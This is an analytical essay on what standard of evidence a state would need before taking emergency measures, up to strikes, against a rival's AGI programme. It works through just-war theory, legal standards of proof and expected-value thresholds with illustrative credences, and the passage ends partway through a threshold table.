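# How much evidence a state needs before treating a rival's AI progress as a supreme emergency

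## What an emergency claim about a rival's AI asserts

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a study of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might change the contest between the United States and China. AGI usually means AI that performs as well as people across a wide variety of tasks. In the study, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama White House, recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

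The South China Morning Post reported the following week that Stokes had also used an online event to urge agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He wants them to study options including diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and the bombing of Chinese data centres. Headlines focused on the bombing, as in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026).

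A state that fears a rival's AI usually cannot see how far the rival has got. It may still have to decide whether to do things it would normally regard as wrong, so it must first settle how sure it needs to be. It could adopt a fixed standard of proof, like those that courts use. It could multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Or it could prepare for the worst case and pay little attention to probability. It cannot apply any of these approaches until someone has spelled out what it claims to know.

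### Supreme emergency

Churchill spoke of a "supreme emergency" facing Britain in 1940, and the philosopher Michael Walzer developed the phrase into a doctrine in *Just and Unjust Wars*. Walzer argued that a state may break moral rules that otherwise bind it when a danger is both near enough and grave enough. He had in mind one of the strictest rules in the ethics of war, the ban on deliberately attacking people who take no part in the fighting.

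In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Bellamy examines the doctrine's two conditions. First, the danger must be imminent. It must be present and real, since fear of a future danger is not enough, and so close that leaders have no other means left of fighting and winning. Second, it must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Every nation at war thinks itself in peril, so an ordinary defeat does not count. Walzer had in mind something like large-scale massacre.

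Walzer's test case is Britain. From 1940 the Royal Air Force bombed German cities, and Walzer thought this justified for as long as Britain faced the threat of a Nazi victory alone and had no other way to strike back. After the Soviet Union and the United States entered the war in 1941, the danger receded and, in Walzer's view, the permission lapsed, although the bombing went on for years. He admitted that he was simplifying. Bellamy replies that the Commonwealth was sending considerable help and that Britain had other options, and he concludes that no emergency justifies killing non-combatants on purpose. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer, partly because the exemption is so narrow that it covers only attacks necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. This disagreement has limited relevance for a government worried about AI, because both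 Lund and Bellamy would deny the exemption if the threat were not both imminent and morally disastrous.

A rival's AI does not fit the first condition well. According to the South China Morning Post, Stokes's options include preventive strikes launched before China has AGI. A preventive attack uses force against a danger expected later, when no attack is imminent. Walzer distrusted wars begun on such grounds. He wrote that people do not want to fight until they are threatened, because "only then can we rightly fight".

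A serious objection to waiting for a visible threat is that nobody might be able to stop a state once it had built a sufficiently strong AI. The last chance to act would then come before any visible threat, and a rule requiring governments to wait for one would in practice forbid them to act at all. This objection may satisfy the part of imminence that requires having no other means left, but not the part that requires a present danger. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the state could not be stopped later, and a government would have to be sure that it was about to lose its last chance to act. Walzer was writing about the far plainer danger of 1940, and he still described the British choice as a wager of a certain crime against an immeasurable evil.

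### A ladder of measures

Bombing is the most extreme response. CNAS (2025) described proposed responses to AGI ranging from a new "Manhattan Project" to military pre-emption, and the measures in between differ enormously in how much harm they do and whom they harm. Five levels of response cover most of this range, and states have used each of them at some time.

The lowest rung is a crash programme, in which a government uses money and emergency powers to develop the technology before its rival. In 2024 a commission that Congress had set up to study China called for a crash programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The United States had begun that project because it feared a German atomic bomb. Even a crash programme can harm people. In 1943 the government evicted about 1,500 people from farms and villages around Hanford, in Washington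 State, to build a plutonium plant.

A state that declares an emergency may also suspend safety rules, as happened at Hanford. In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, the plant dissolved reactor fuel that had cooled for about sixteen days instead of the usual three months or so, and let the radioactive iodine drift over the surrounding towns. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. Nobody warned the residents, who found out in 1986. Proposals for AI have so far been milder. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a Chinese "moonshot" programme to reach AGI, in which the players often favoured relaxing energy regulations so that American laboratories could grow faster.

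Trade controls shift the harm abroad. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The burden falls on firms and their customers, most of whom have nothing to do with any attempt at dominance, but a government can lift a control as soon as it learns it was wrong.

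In February 1943, British-trained Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water cells at Vemork, in occupied Norway, to hold back German atomic research. A year later, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany, killing fourteen Norwegians on board. Sabotage of an AI program would probably be quieter. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes, who suggests that a state that has fallen behind could attack the leader's systems by physical infiltration or over the network, and guesses that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

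Military strikes are the most extreme measure. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad before it had begun to run, because Israel's government expected Iraq to use it for a bomb. The South China Morning Post noted that Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though Iran did so during a war and not to keep anyone from building AGI. Neither attack was on a large nuclear power. Stokes himself lists general war between the two rivals among the risks planners would have to consider.

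### Four claims in one

An official who argues for bombing a data centre because "the rival is close to decisive capability" is making at least four claims: that the rival is trying to build very advanced AI; that it is close to succeeding; that the AI would be decisive, meaning strong enough to let its owner override the resistance of every other state; and that the owner would use it to destroy other states' independence. If any of these claims is false, there may still be a problem, but it is a different and usually smaller one.

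A *credence* is how likely someone thinks a claim is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The credences below are illustrative and don't describe any actual country.

| Claim | Credence, if the claims above it are true | Credence that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is trying | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It is near | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| The capability would be decisive | 0.4 | 0.096 |
| The rival would use it to destroy others' independence | 0.5 | 0.048 |

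In symbols, with T, N, D and U for the four claims in order and a bar for "given that":

P(T, N, D, U) = P(T) × P(N | T) × P(D | T, N) × P(U | T, N, D) = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.048

Someone who gives three of the four claims at least a 40 per cent chance of being true, and the other a 30 per cent chance, should put the probability that all four are true, and so that there is an emergency, at about 5 per cent.

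Every probability after the first has to be conditional on the claims before it. For example, a state that is not trying to build AGI is unlikely to be near it, so the 0.3 for nearness applies only to cases in which the rival is trying. Whether China is trying is disputed. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, while Stokes sees a messy mixture of aims. An analyst who forgot the condition and estimated how likely the rival is to be near AGI would get 0.24, which already allows for the chance that it is not trying. Multiplying that by 0.8 counts the same doubt twice. Repeating the mistake down the whole table gives 0.8 × 0.24 × 0.096 × 0.048, which is less than one in a thousand.

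How decisive a rival's success would be depends partly on how the rival got close to artificial superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that superintelligence has no discrete threshold at which a country that arrives a week early wins everything, so the size of the gap matters. If the rival has caught up because the methods are widely known, other states are probably close behind. The same news that raises the second credence (that the rival is near) should then lower the third (that its success would be decisive). A secret breakthrough would raise both.

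The third claim is also the one informed people disagree about most. The talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns of AI that designs new bioweapons in minutes, cyberweapons that evolve quickly, and thousands of autonomous drones that kill a government's leaders overnight. Stokes is less alarmed, arguing that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a cost that compares well with other ways of doing the same job, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* notes that people have compared earlier technologies of this general type, such as computer networks, to nuclear weapons, and that scholars have found the comparisons misleading. That is a reason to keep the third credence well below 1, but only a weak reason to put it near 0, because none of those technologies could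 take over the work of the people who used them.

The fourth claim has to be conditional because power changes what states do. How a government behaves while others can resist it is only indirect evidence of how it would behave if they could not. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, criticised this part of the argument when he told the South China Morning Post that it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres over how China might or might not use them in the future. The fourth claim also connects the argument to Walzer. IAPS counts China as "near-totally disempowered" by American superintelligence if the Communist Party falls or if the country merely stops being a great power. Losing that status would be a serious harm, but Walzer's second condition requires much more.

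Adding 0.2 to each of the four credences raises the total to 0.21, and subtracting 0.2 from each lowers it to 0.0036. Two analysts who differ only moderately at every step can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of almost sixty, and they will not settle that disagreement unless they compare the steps.

Breaking a danger into a chain of claims can make any danger look small, since each added claim lowers the product. The table describes only one route to disaster, and a full estimate would have to add the others. Stokes's list of ways AGI could shift power includes large-scale loss of control, in which the rival's system does the damage and the rival's intentions hardly matter. That route does not depend on the fourth claim. But the state's own laboratories could lose control of a system too, which makes this risk an odd argument for a crash programme.

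Either side can make the same chain of claims about the other. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers whether Walzer's idea is neutral, meaning that a country's enemies may invoke it too. If it is, Beijing can fill in the same table about Washington, and it would have little reason to doubt the first row, since American companies say openly that they are trying.

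### How evidence moves the numbers

Stokes stipulates in his study that AGI is imminent or already exists. Wilkins took him to be assuming that AGI is inevitable, but Stokes declines to judge whether it will come. The stipulation is reasonable for an analysis, but a government deciding whether to act has to estimate the second row of the table from what its agencies observe.

An observation's *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly it supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that a rival starts work on an enormous data centre, and that a state near AGI would do this with probability 0.6 and any other state with probability 0.4. The ratio is 1.5. If the credence that the rival is both trying and near was 0.24 before the news, the odds were 24 to 76. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives 36 to 76, a credence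 of 0.32, and raises the credence in the whole emergency claim from about 5 per cent to 6. A stolen test result with a ratio of 10 would instead give odds of 240 to 76, a credence of 0.76, and a total of about 15 per cent. Evidence with a high ratio may be hard to get. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* points out that AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of sites around the world already have, and gives off no radiation for a sensor to detect.

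Even perfect espionage can raise the total only so far. If a spy proved beyond doubt that the rival was about to succeed, the first two credences would rise to 1, and if the other two stayed the same, the total would be 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. It would still be uncertain how much the technology can do and what a government would choose to do with it, and the rival's own leaders may not know either. If agencies took up Stokes's suggestion and listed the intelligence they need, they would find that much of what they can collect bears on the first half of the argument.

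A state can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is taking emergency measures against a threat that is not real, and a *missed threat* is failing to act against one that is. At a credence of 0.048, a thousand situations like this one would include 48 real emergencies and 952 others. A government that acted every time would raise about twenty false alarms for each threat it stopped, while one that never acted would miss all 48 threats. An *evidence threshold* is a policy between these extremes. It is the lowest credence at which a given measure is justified, and it can differ between a chip licence and an air raid, which also rest on different claims. A state might defend a licensing rule by arguing that the rival is trying and near, which has a credence of 0.24 in the table, whereas the case for an air raid depends on all four claims in the table.

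## Standards of proof proposed by philosophers and lawyers

A government could choose its evidence threshold before any crisis and apply it whatever the stakes. Criminal courts do something similar, requiring the same standard of proof for murder as for theft. Philosophers of war and international lawyers have proposed several thresholds of this kind for the use of force. They disagree about how high the threshold should be and what the evidence has to prove.

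### Walzer's wager

In his chapter on supreme emergency, Walzer imagines holding power in 1940 and having to decide whether to bomb German cities. He asks whether to wager a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against an "immeasurable evil", a Nazi triumph. The crime is determinate because the bombing will certainly kill civilians, but the benefit is uncertain because Germany might lose without the bombing or win despite it. Walzer supposes only that Germany's eventual defeat would be far less probable without the bombing. He sees no sense in putting figures on these probabilities, and he doubts that different figures would affect the moral argument "unless they were very different".

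So he does not require certainty. "A wager is not an experiment", he writes, and even a leader who bombs and wins may never learn whether the bombing was necessary. In his view, the more certain a German victory looked without the bombers, the easier it was to justify using them. He rules out the wager if there is a reasonable chance of avoiding the evil some other way. He also expects the leader to have studied the case closely, taken the best advice available and looked for alternatives, and to have a perception of danger that is not "hysterical or self-serving".

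Walzer's example does not justify committing a crime whenever there is a small chance of an immeasurable evil. Nobody in London in 1940 had to estimate whether Hitler was trying to conquer Europe, or what he would do with it. The British were unsure how the war would go and whether bombing would change its course. A government worried about a rival's AI is unsure of all four claims in the emergency argument, and also of whether its own measure would work. If sabotage had an even chance of stopping the rival's programme, the illustrative 5 per cent chance of a real emergency would mean about a 2.4 per cent chance that the sabotage averted one.

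Jeremy Waldron suggests a reason why Walzer gives no number. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Waldron reads him as thinking aloud about what happens when the stakes rise so high that the ordinary restraints on fighting stop being viable, not as proposing an amendment to the laws of war. On this reading, Walzer had no need to say how a court or a cabinet should apply the idea.

Walzer comes closer to a usable standard when he discusses striking first. He requires a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk. The signs of danger must be current and specific. He contrasts this standard with that of Emmerich de Vattel, a Swiss jurist of the 1750s, who would have let states act against an ambitious neighbour that was about to become much more powerful. Vattel was thinking of Louis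 XIV, whose grandson was offered the Spanish throne in 1700. Britain and its allies went to war over the succession, and Vattel later admitted that they had been too suspicious.

Walzer argues that a neighbour's growing power does not even begin to justify war. He also does not count the usual preparations of an arms race as a threat, unless they break a limit that the parties have agreed on, formally or tacitly. A rival's chip orders and data centres look very much like such preparations. Under this test, a government could be certain that its rival was months from AGI and still have no right to attack, because that would prove nothing about the rival's intentions towards it.

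Walzer asks for less evidence when the measure is milder. In the preface to the 2006 edition of *Just and Unjust Wars*, he discusses the embargo, the weapons inspections and the no-fly zones in Iraq after 1991, which he calls force short of war. He argues that a "reasonable perception of the dangers" can justify such force because it lacks war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. Someone might defend a cyberattack on a foreign laboratory in the same way, but the defence would depend on knowing that the attack would stay short of war. That was easier to know about Iraq in the 1990s than it is about a nuclear power.

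### Acting on evidence that turns out to be wrong

Suppose a government sabotages a laboratory because every sign suggests that the laboratory is weeks away from a decisive capability, and then learns that it was years away. Philosophers would say that the sabotage was wrong in the *fact-relative* sense, given how things were, but may have been right in the *evidence-relative* sense, given what the government had reason to believe. Leaders can only act on the evidence they have, so an evidence threshold is a standard for evidence-relative justification.

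The philosopher Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, complains that just war theory has listed facts and neglected what anyone can know about them. He sets out four factual conditions for attacking first: the threat to the state's existence must be substantial, an attack must really be coming, that attack must be unjust, and waiting must seriously increase the risk. He adds that the state must have strong objective grounds for believing that each condition is met. The decision to attack is right if the state has those grounds, but the attack itself is justified only if the four conditions are also true.

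For Dipert, a government must feel sure and must also have good reason to think that its sources have usually been right about such things. Satellite analysts can point to decades of missile counts, but no agency has a comparable record of estimating how close a foreign programme is to decisive AI, because no such estimate has yet been confirmed or refuted.

Iraq shows how hard the standard is to apply. Dipert thought it had been highly rational in 2003 to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, even though it had none, and he denied that their absence alone proved the US government had fallen short of the threshold. But he doubted that chemical weapons were a grave enough threat to justify the war, and thought the case about nuclear and biological weapons almost certainly too weak. The philosopher McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, writes that there was no good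 reason to suppose that Iraq had the arsenal the Bush administration described. Both men wrote after the invasion, when neither needed to win support for it. If they could disagree about what the evidence supported, a cabinet that already wants to act will probably judge its own evidence good enough.

A state that meets the threshold still owes something to the people it harms. McMahan imagines a five-year-old with a rare combination of genes that gives him a better than 99 per cent chance of becoming a serial killer. The child has committed no crime. Perhaps society may lock him away, but it would be quarantining him rather than punishing him. It would also wrong him and owe him compensation, because it would have overridden his rights to protect others when he had done nothing to lose them. Technicians in a data centre that a foreign government had bombed on excellent evidence could likewise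 say that their rights had been overridden and that they had done nothing to lose them.

### How many preventive attacks would pass

Dipert argues that whatever threshold of evidence we choose, the evidence for some preventive wars will exceed it. Rulers used to go to war on a handwritten note or a rumour that a distant army had crossed the border, and we think some of those wars were justified. A modern state with satellites and intercepted messages may have better evidence of an attack next year than those rulers had of an attack last week. Dipert thinks that if a state knew, with the certainty of a mathematical proof, that an attack would come in two years and that acting now would save many lives, it would be permitted to act and probably obliged to.

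This shows that a justified preventive war is possible, which is a modest result, and Dipert does not claim that such wars are common. The evidence must be overwhelming and "all but certain", he writes, and evidence that a danger is "somewhat likely" never suffices. He offers a rough formula for how the justification J grows:

J ∝ P × H × W

P is the probability of harm from a surprise attack, H is the amount of harm and W is the danger in waiting. Each must also exceed its own minimum. The minimum for P makes this a threshold view, because no amount of harm can make up for a probability below it.

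Dipert also proposes that a state should be about 90 per cent accurate when it attacks preventively. He bases this on computer simulations in which two players repeatedly chose between attacking and keeping the peace, and some attacked in anticipation. Total destruction rose when mistaken preventive attacks went much above 10 per cent of cases. He warns that the result is highly sensitive to the payoffs he assumed. The players could also recover from an attack and play another round, whereas the fear about decisive AI is that there would be no chance to recover.

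A state that judges 90 per cent of situations correctly can still be wrong in most of its attacks. Of the thousand situations described earlier, 48 are real emergencies and 952 are not. If the state correctly identifies 90 per cent of each group, it will attack in 43 of the real emergencies and in 95 of the other cases, so fewer than a third of its attacks will be against real threats. For nine in ten of its attacks to be against real threats, it needs a credence of about 0.9 when it attacks. Raising its credence from 0.048 to 0.9 requires evidence for the whole emergency claim with a likelihood ratio of nearly 180. Even proof that the rival was about to succeed would raise that credence only to 0.2.

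Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, argues for dropping the imminence requirement and judging threats by their certainty alone. He compares a state that faces a 5 per cent chance of attack in three days with one that faces a 95 per cent chance of attack in ten years, where in both cases only an immediate strike would help. Theories that rely on imminence permit the first state to strike and forbid the second, and Vergara thinks they should do the reverse. He argues that a threat's nearness in time matters only because near events are usually easier to predict.

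If Vergara is right, a state need not wait until a rival's AI is an imminent danger, but it must be nearly certain of the threat. He holds that uncertain threats do not justify force, partly because people have a duty not to take serious risks with others' lives. He compares buying a knife, which is weak evidence that someone means to stab anybody, with reaching for a knife while shouting threats. Large purchases of computing power are closer to buying the knife, since companies buy chips for many reasons. Vergara admits that an economic or political crisis could upset any ten-year forecast, but he considers this a practical difficulty that leaves his distinction intact. He may well be right, but a government would still need a way to reach 95 per cent certainty.

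McMahan argues that a state's intentions are harder to establish than one person's. He describes a man who will soon be temporarily paralysed, and whose old enemy has announced that he will kill him then and has written the plan in a diary. The police do not believe the victim. Killing the enemy first seems justified, even though the attack is not imminent, because the enemy's intentions are unusually plain. A state's many officials, by contrast, have conflicting goals and answer to different institutions. McMahan invites readers to count how many predictions about the behaviour of states in last year's newspapers came true. He concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but is very rarely justifiable in practice.

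McMahan's second reason is that a preventive war would kill soldiers who may know nothing of their leaders' plans, some of whom would have left the army before the aggression began. Engineers who train a general-purpose model are even further from any decision to dominate other countries. He thinks that to attack people who have done nothing to make themselves liable, a state would have to show that holding back would be disastrous, counting everyone's interests impartially.

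McMahan allows that Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor may have been legitimate. Iraq had so much oil that its claim to want the reactor for electricity was implausible, an official Baghdad newspaper had written that the reactor was for use against "the Zionist enemy", and the reactor would soon be too radioactive to bomb. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, although McMahan says it caused no casualties. Even this favourable case therefore involved the kind of killing he finds hardest to defend.

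McMahan also thinks that a wrongful act can make a state liable to preventive force. If Iraq had possessed the banned weapons in 2003, it would have been violating the 1991 ceasefire, which would have contributed to its liability. No treaty forbids building AGI, so a government could not use this argument against a rival merely for building it.

### A standard that rivals could use too

In 2003 the US government gave three main reasons for regarding Iraq as a threat: it had weapons of mass destruction, it had recently fought aggressive wars, and its leaders made belligerent speeches. McMahan points out that all three were true of the United States. A government that proposes a standard of proof has to accept the results when other governments apply it, and most citizens of most countries believe that any threat their own side poses is just.

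In *Preventive War* (2004), whose central sections appeared in Russian as Luban (2016), the legal philosopher David Luban tests a doctrine by asking what would happen if every state followed it. He rejects a general permission for preventive war because it would make wars too frequent and too routine, but he accepts a narrower rule for serious threats from rogue states. His restrictions also exclude wars to protect a country's interest in a higher standard of living, and wars against threats whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate acts. They would rule out war over much of the current anxiety about AI, which is often about a rival's economy pulling ahead.

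The exception for rogue states is difficult to use between great powers. Washington and Beijing would each reject the label and might apply it to the other, and nobody above them could settle the matter. Without the label, the two are left with a general rule that either may invoke. Such a rule would also bear hardest on whichever country was more open about its work, because its rivals could most easily collect the evidence they needed. This is a perverse result, since secrecy is what makes the problem so hard. (What several states do when they all act on one standard with imperfect evidence is a question for game models.)

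Dipert thinks a public promise never to strike first would also lead to more wars, by encouraging hostile states to prepare attacks in safety. He may be right about a state whose rivals are few and reckless. The argument is weaker when the rival has nuclear weapons and its own reasons to fear a first strike.

Another approach relies on conventions instead of judging each case. When the facts are unclear, leaders cannot directly apply a principle such as "kill only those who are liable, and only when necessary", because they do not know who is liable or what is necessary. They may do better over many cases by keeping to a convention such as the ban on attacking civilians. The convention only has to go wrong less often than frightened people would if they worked out the answer afresh each time. On this view, a supreme emergency is the rare occasion when the facts are clear enough for anyone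 to see that keeping to the convention would defeat its purpose.

On this view, uncertainty about a rival is the reason for having the rules, though officials often treat it as a reason to relax them. Dipert lends this some support by calling the requirement of imminence a wise rule of thumb, because governments that wait usually learn more and catch some of their mistakes. The view's weakness is that existing conventions come from wars after which the losers could usually recover, and nobody has experience of a capability that would make recovery impossible. That is a good reason to reconsider the conventions in a calm year, but a much worse reason for one government to discard them in secret during a crisis.

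### What courts require

Lawyers distinguish the *burden* of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, from the *standard* of proof, how strong the evidence must be. American courts use three main standards. For an article published in 1982, C. M. A. McCauliff asked federal judges to express these standards as probabilities. The second column gives the rough averages of their answers, and the last column applies those averages to an argument with four steps, like the one about a rival's AI.

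| Standard | Judges' average | Credence needed at each of four equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities (most civil cases) | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Clear and convincing evidence (for example, ending parental rights) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt (criminal cases) | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The last column matters because courts normally apply the standard to each element of a case separately. If a government showed that each of its four claims had a 0.75 probability of being true, given the claims before it, it could say it had clear and convincing evidence for each one. But the probability that the whole argument was true would be 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. A useful standard for emergency measures would therefore have to apply to the whole argument.

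American law has one close parallel to preventive force, the confinement of people whom doctors think dangerous. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court considered how much evidence a state needs to commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. It required clear and convincing evidence. It thought the balance of probabilities too low a standard when a person's liberty was at stake, but it declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt because psychiatrists might never be able to prove future danger to that standard. The Court thus chose a lower standard that predictions of danger could meet. That is harder to accept for an air raid, which causes irreversible deaths, than for commitment, since a hospital can release a patient held by mistake.

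In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice required the United States to show that Iran had carried out an armed attack against it. The US Navy had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, during the war between Iran and Iraq. The United States claimed self-defense because an Iranian missile had hit a US-flagged tanker and an Iranian mine had damaged a US frigate. The Court found the evidence about the missile insufficient. Mines in the same area as the one that hit the frigate had serial numbers matching those of mines on a captured Iranian vessel, which the Court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

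The judges never named the standard they were applying, and one of them, Rosalyn Higgins, criticised the Court for that in a separate opinion. The standard was evidently stricter than a balance of probabilities, which matching serial numbers would surely have met. The Court was also judging events fifteen years in the past, with lawyers for both governments before it. If such evidence about a mine that had already exploded was not enough, a forecast about the intentions of a state that does not yet have the weapon would have little chance of meeting the same standard.

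Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American international lawyer, argued in *Evidence of Terror* (2002) that a state claiming self-defence should have clear and convincing evidence. Governments sometimes talk as though they accept a similar standard. In October 2001 NATO's secretary general called the evidence that al-Qaeda was behind the September attacks "clear and compelling". O'Connell's standard is a reasonable compromise, because a balance of probabilities seems too little for killing people, while a state under attack cannot summon witnesses or build a criminal case. But it applies to proof of an attack that has happened or is under way, and she does not think better evidence would make a preventive war lawful.

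In *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2009), Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor who had worked on security policy in the US government, argues that a strict demand for proof may reward a suspected state for hiding what it has. He favours an objective test of reasonable necessity. Under this test, a state could lawfully use force on a reasonable belief that later proved false, and the suspected state's conduct, including a refusal to clear up doubts, would help determine what was reasonable.

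Treating secrecy as evidence made sense for Iraq, which had a duty under UN resolutions to disclose its weapons programmes. It makes less sense for AI, because no country has a duty to let foreigners inspect its models, and companies everywhere guard them from thieves and competitors. A rival would keep its laboratories closed whether or not it was close to decisive capability. Secrecy therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change a state's estimate of the rival's progress, unless the rival had first agreed to be open.

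Governments have also written standards for their own use. *Just Strike* (Huntsman, 2018), a thesis by a US Air Force major, describes American guidance for strikes on suspected terrorists outside active war zones, which required "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Huntsman also separates two scales that outsiders tend to confuse. Intelligence analysts use words like "remote" and "nearly certain" for how likely an event is, and "low", "medium" or "high" confidence for how good the information behind the judgement is. A threshold based on likelihood alone would let a government act on a high probability estimate drawn from poor information.

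In 2007 the United States considered bombing a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President Bush that the reactor was part of a nuclear weapons programme. But Huntsman recounts that the agency could not find a reprocessing plant or any work on a warhead, so it had low confidence that Syria could make a weapon. The United States decided against a strike, and Israel bombed the reactor in September. The CIA had reported the strong evidence for one step of the argument separately from the weak evidence for another, which let the president see which step lacked support.

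### Review before and after

A weakness of all these standards is that the government that wants to act usually judges its own evidence. As a partial remedy, Dipert proposes treating a state's failure to persuade several like-minded countries, preferably ones with their own intelligence services, as strong evidence that it has not met the threshold. He thought the objections of Germany, Mexico and others in 2003 counted against the Iraq war, but that support from Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough. This is a generous reading, since allies that rely on the same reports add little confirmation. The test would work better if it counted only governments that had checked the evidence themselves.

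In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a more formal procedure. A state would first present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to an impartial investigation after any use of force. If the investigators found that the threat had not been real, the state would have to pay for the damage. If the threat had been real, the countries that had opposed action would share the costs. If the Council blocked a well-founded request, a coalition of democracies could approve it on the same terms. The scheme gives both the state and its opponents a reason to report honestly what they believe.

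Critics reply that the best evidence is often secret and that there may be no time to present it. A government with a source inside a rival's laboratory cannot describe what the source saw to a council that includes the rival. This is a serious objection, but governments have sometimes revealed more than they wanted to. In October 1962 the United States showed the Security Council spy-plane photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. In February 2003 it presented intelligence about Iraq, and several members were rightly unconvinced. Secrecy and deadlines are less of a problem for the second half of the scheme, because investigators can examine secret evidence years later, when its release can no longer harm anyone.

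AI is a bigger problem for Buchanan and Keohane's proposal than either secrecy or haste. The United States and China both have a veto, so the Security Council would never approve action against either of them. A coalition of democracies would exclude China and fail Luban's test. Investigation afterwards would also be difficult. Inspectors in Iraq could search for weapons and report that there were none, but a strike on a data centre may destroy the records of how far the work had got, and nobody could check what the owner would have done with the finished system. If the emergency measure was a crash programme that succeeded, the state under investigation might have the decisive capability, and no commission could penalise it.

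### Whether any number is arbitrary

Nobody can explain why a credence of 0.90 should permit an act that 0.89 forbids. Vergara replies that theories of imminence have the same difficulty, since they do not specify how many days count as imminent. That is true, but it shows only that his opponents are no better off. Ordinary law provides a better answer. A speed limit of 50 could as well have been 48, but it is still useful because drivers know it in advance and cannot renegotiate it when they are late. The exact figure is arbitrary, but only within a range that can be justified. Similarly, a government that published its threshold in a quiet year would find it harder to decide during a scare that 0.6 was enough.

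Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on killing under uncertainty, rejects the idea that killing becomes permissible once we are confident enough that it is permissible. Under a fixed threshold, an act that risks one innocent life requires the same confidence as an act that risks thousands, and confidence of 0.99 counts no more than confidence that barely passes. Lazar would weigh the possible wrongs by their probability, giving heavy weight to people's rights, so that killing someone who is 40 per cent likely to be innocent is worse than killing someone who is 10 per cent likely to be. Huntsman adapts this approach for military commanders. The approach leads towards deriving the threshold from the harm each kind of error would do, as calculations of expected value try to do.

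A defender of thresholds can accept much of this and still, like Dipert, keep a minimum standard of proof for acts that kill innocent people. The minimum would guard against justifying such acts by assuming an enormous harm. It would be less useful for trade controls, which do less harm and which a government can reverse. Lazar's weighing seems a more sensible guide for those.

The choice between the proposed thresholds makes little difference for an air raid. Even with all four illustrative credences raised by 0.2, the probability of a real emergency is only 0.21, well below the balance of probabilities, the weakest of the three legal standards. A government would have to be far more confident about what its rival could and would do before the choice between 0.75 and 0.9 mattered.

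## Expected value and the cost of the two errors

A government that reasons by *expected value* weights each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best total. The confidence it needs before acting therefore depends on the stakes, whereas a fixed standard of proof would require the same confidence for a chip licence as for an air raid.

The American judge Richard Posner (2004), in *Preventive War Commentary*, applied this reasoning to war. He argued that a rational government compares costs and benefits, so it should not rule out a war merely because the enemy's attack is remote. He conceded that the likelihood and size of a remote attack are hard to gauge, as the failure to find weapons in Iraq had just shown, but he did not think this a compelling argument against preventive war. His son Eric Posner and Alan Sykes (2005) took a similar approach in *Optimal War and Jus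 Ad Bellum*, which modelled decisions to use force against "rogue" states and argued that the law might properly allow pre-emptive self-defence under certain conditions. Simple algebra gives a first idea of what those conditions might be.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a government is considering one measure against one threat. Let p be its credence that the threat is real, and L the loss if the threat is real and the government does nothing. The measure does harm H whether or not the threat is real. If the threat is real, the measure prevents a share e of the loss. An e of 0.5 could mean that the measure halves the loss, or that it has an even chance of preventing all of it.

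The two options have these expected costs:

waiting: p × L

acting: H + p × (1 − e) × L

Acting is better if it costs less. Subtracting p × (1 − e) × L from both sides leaves the condition p × e × L > H, which means that the expected loss the measure prevents must exceed the harm it does. Dividing by e × L gives the evidence threshold:

p* = H / (e × L)

The table takes L as 100 units and e as 0.5.

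| Harm done by the measure (H) | Calculation | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 / 50 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 30 / 50 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 60 / 50 | 1.20 |

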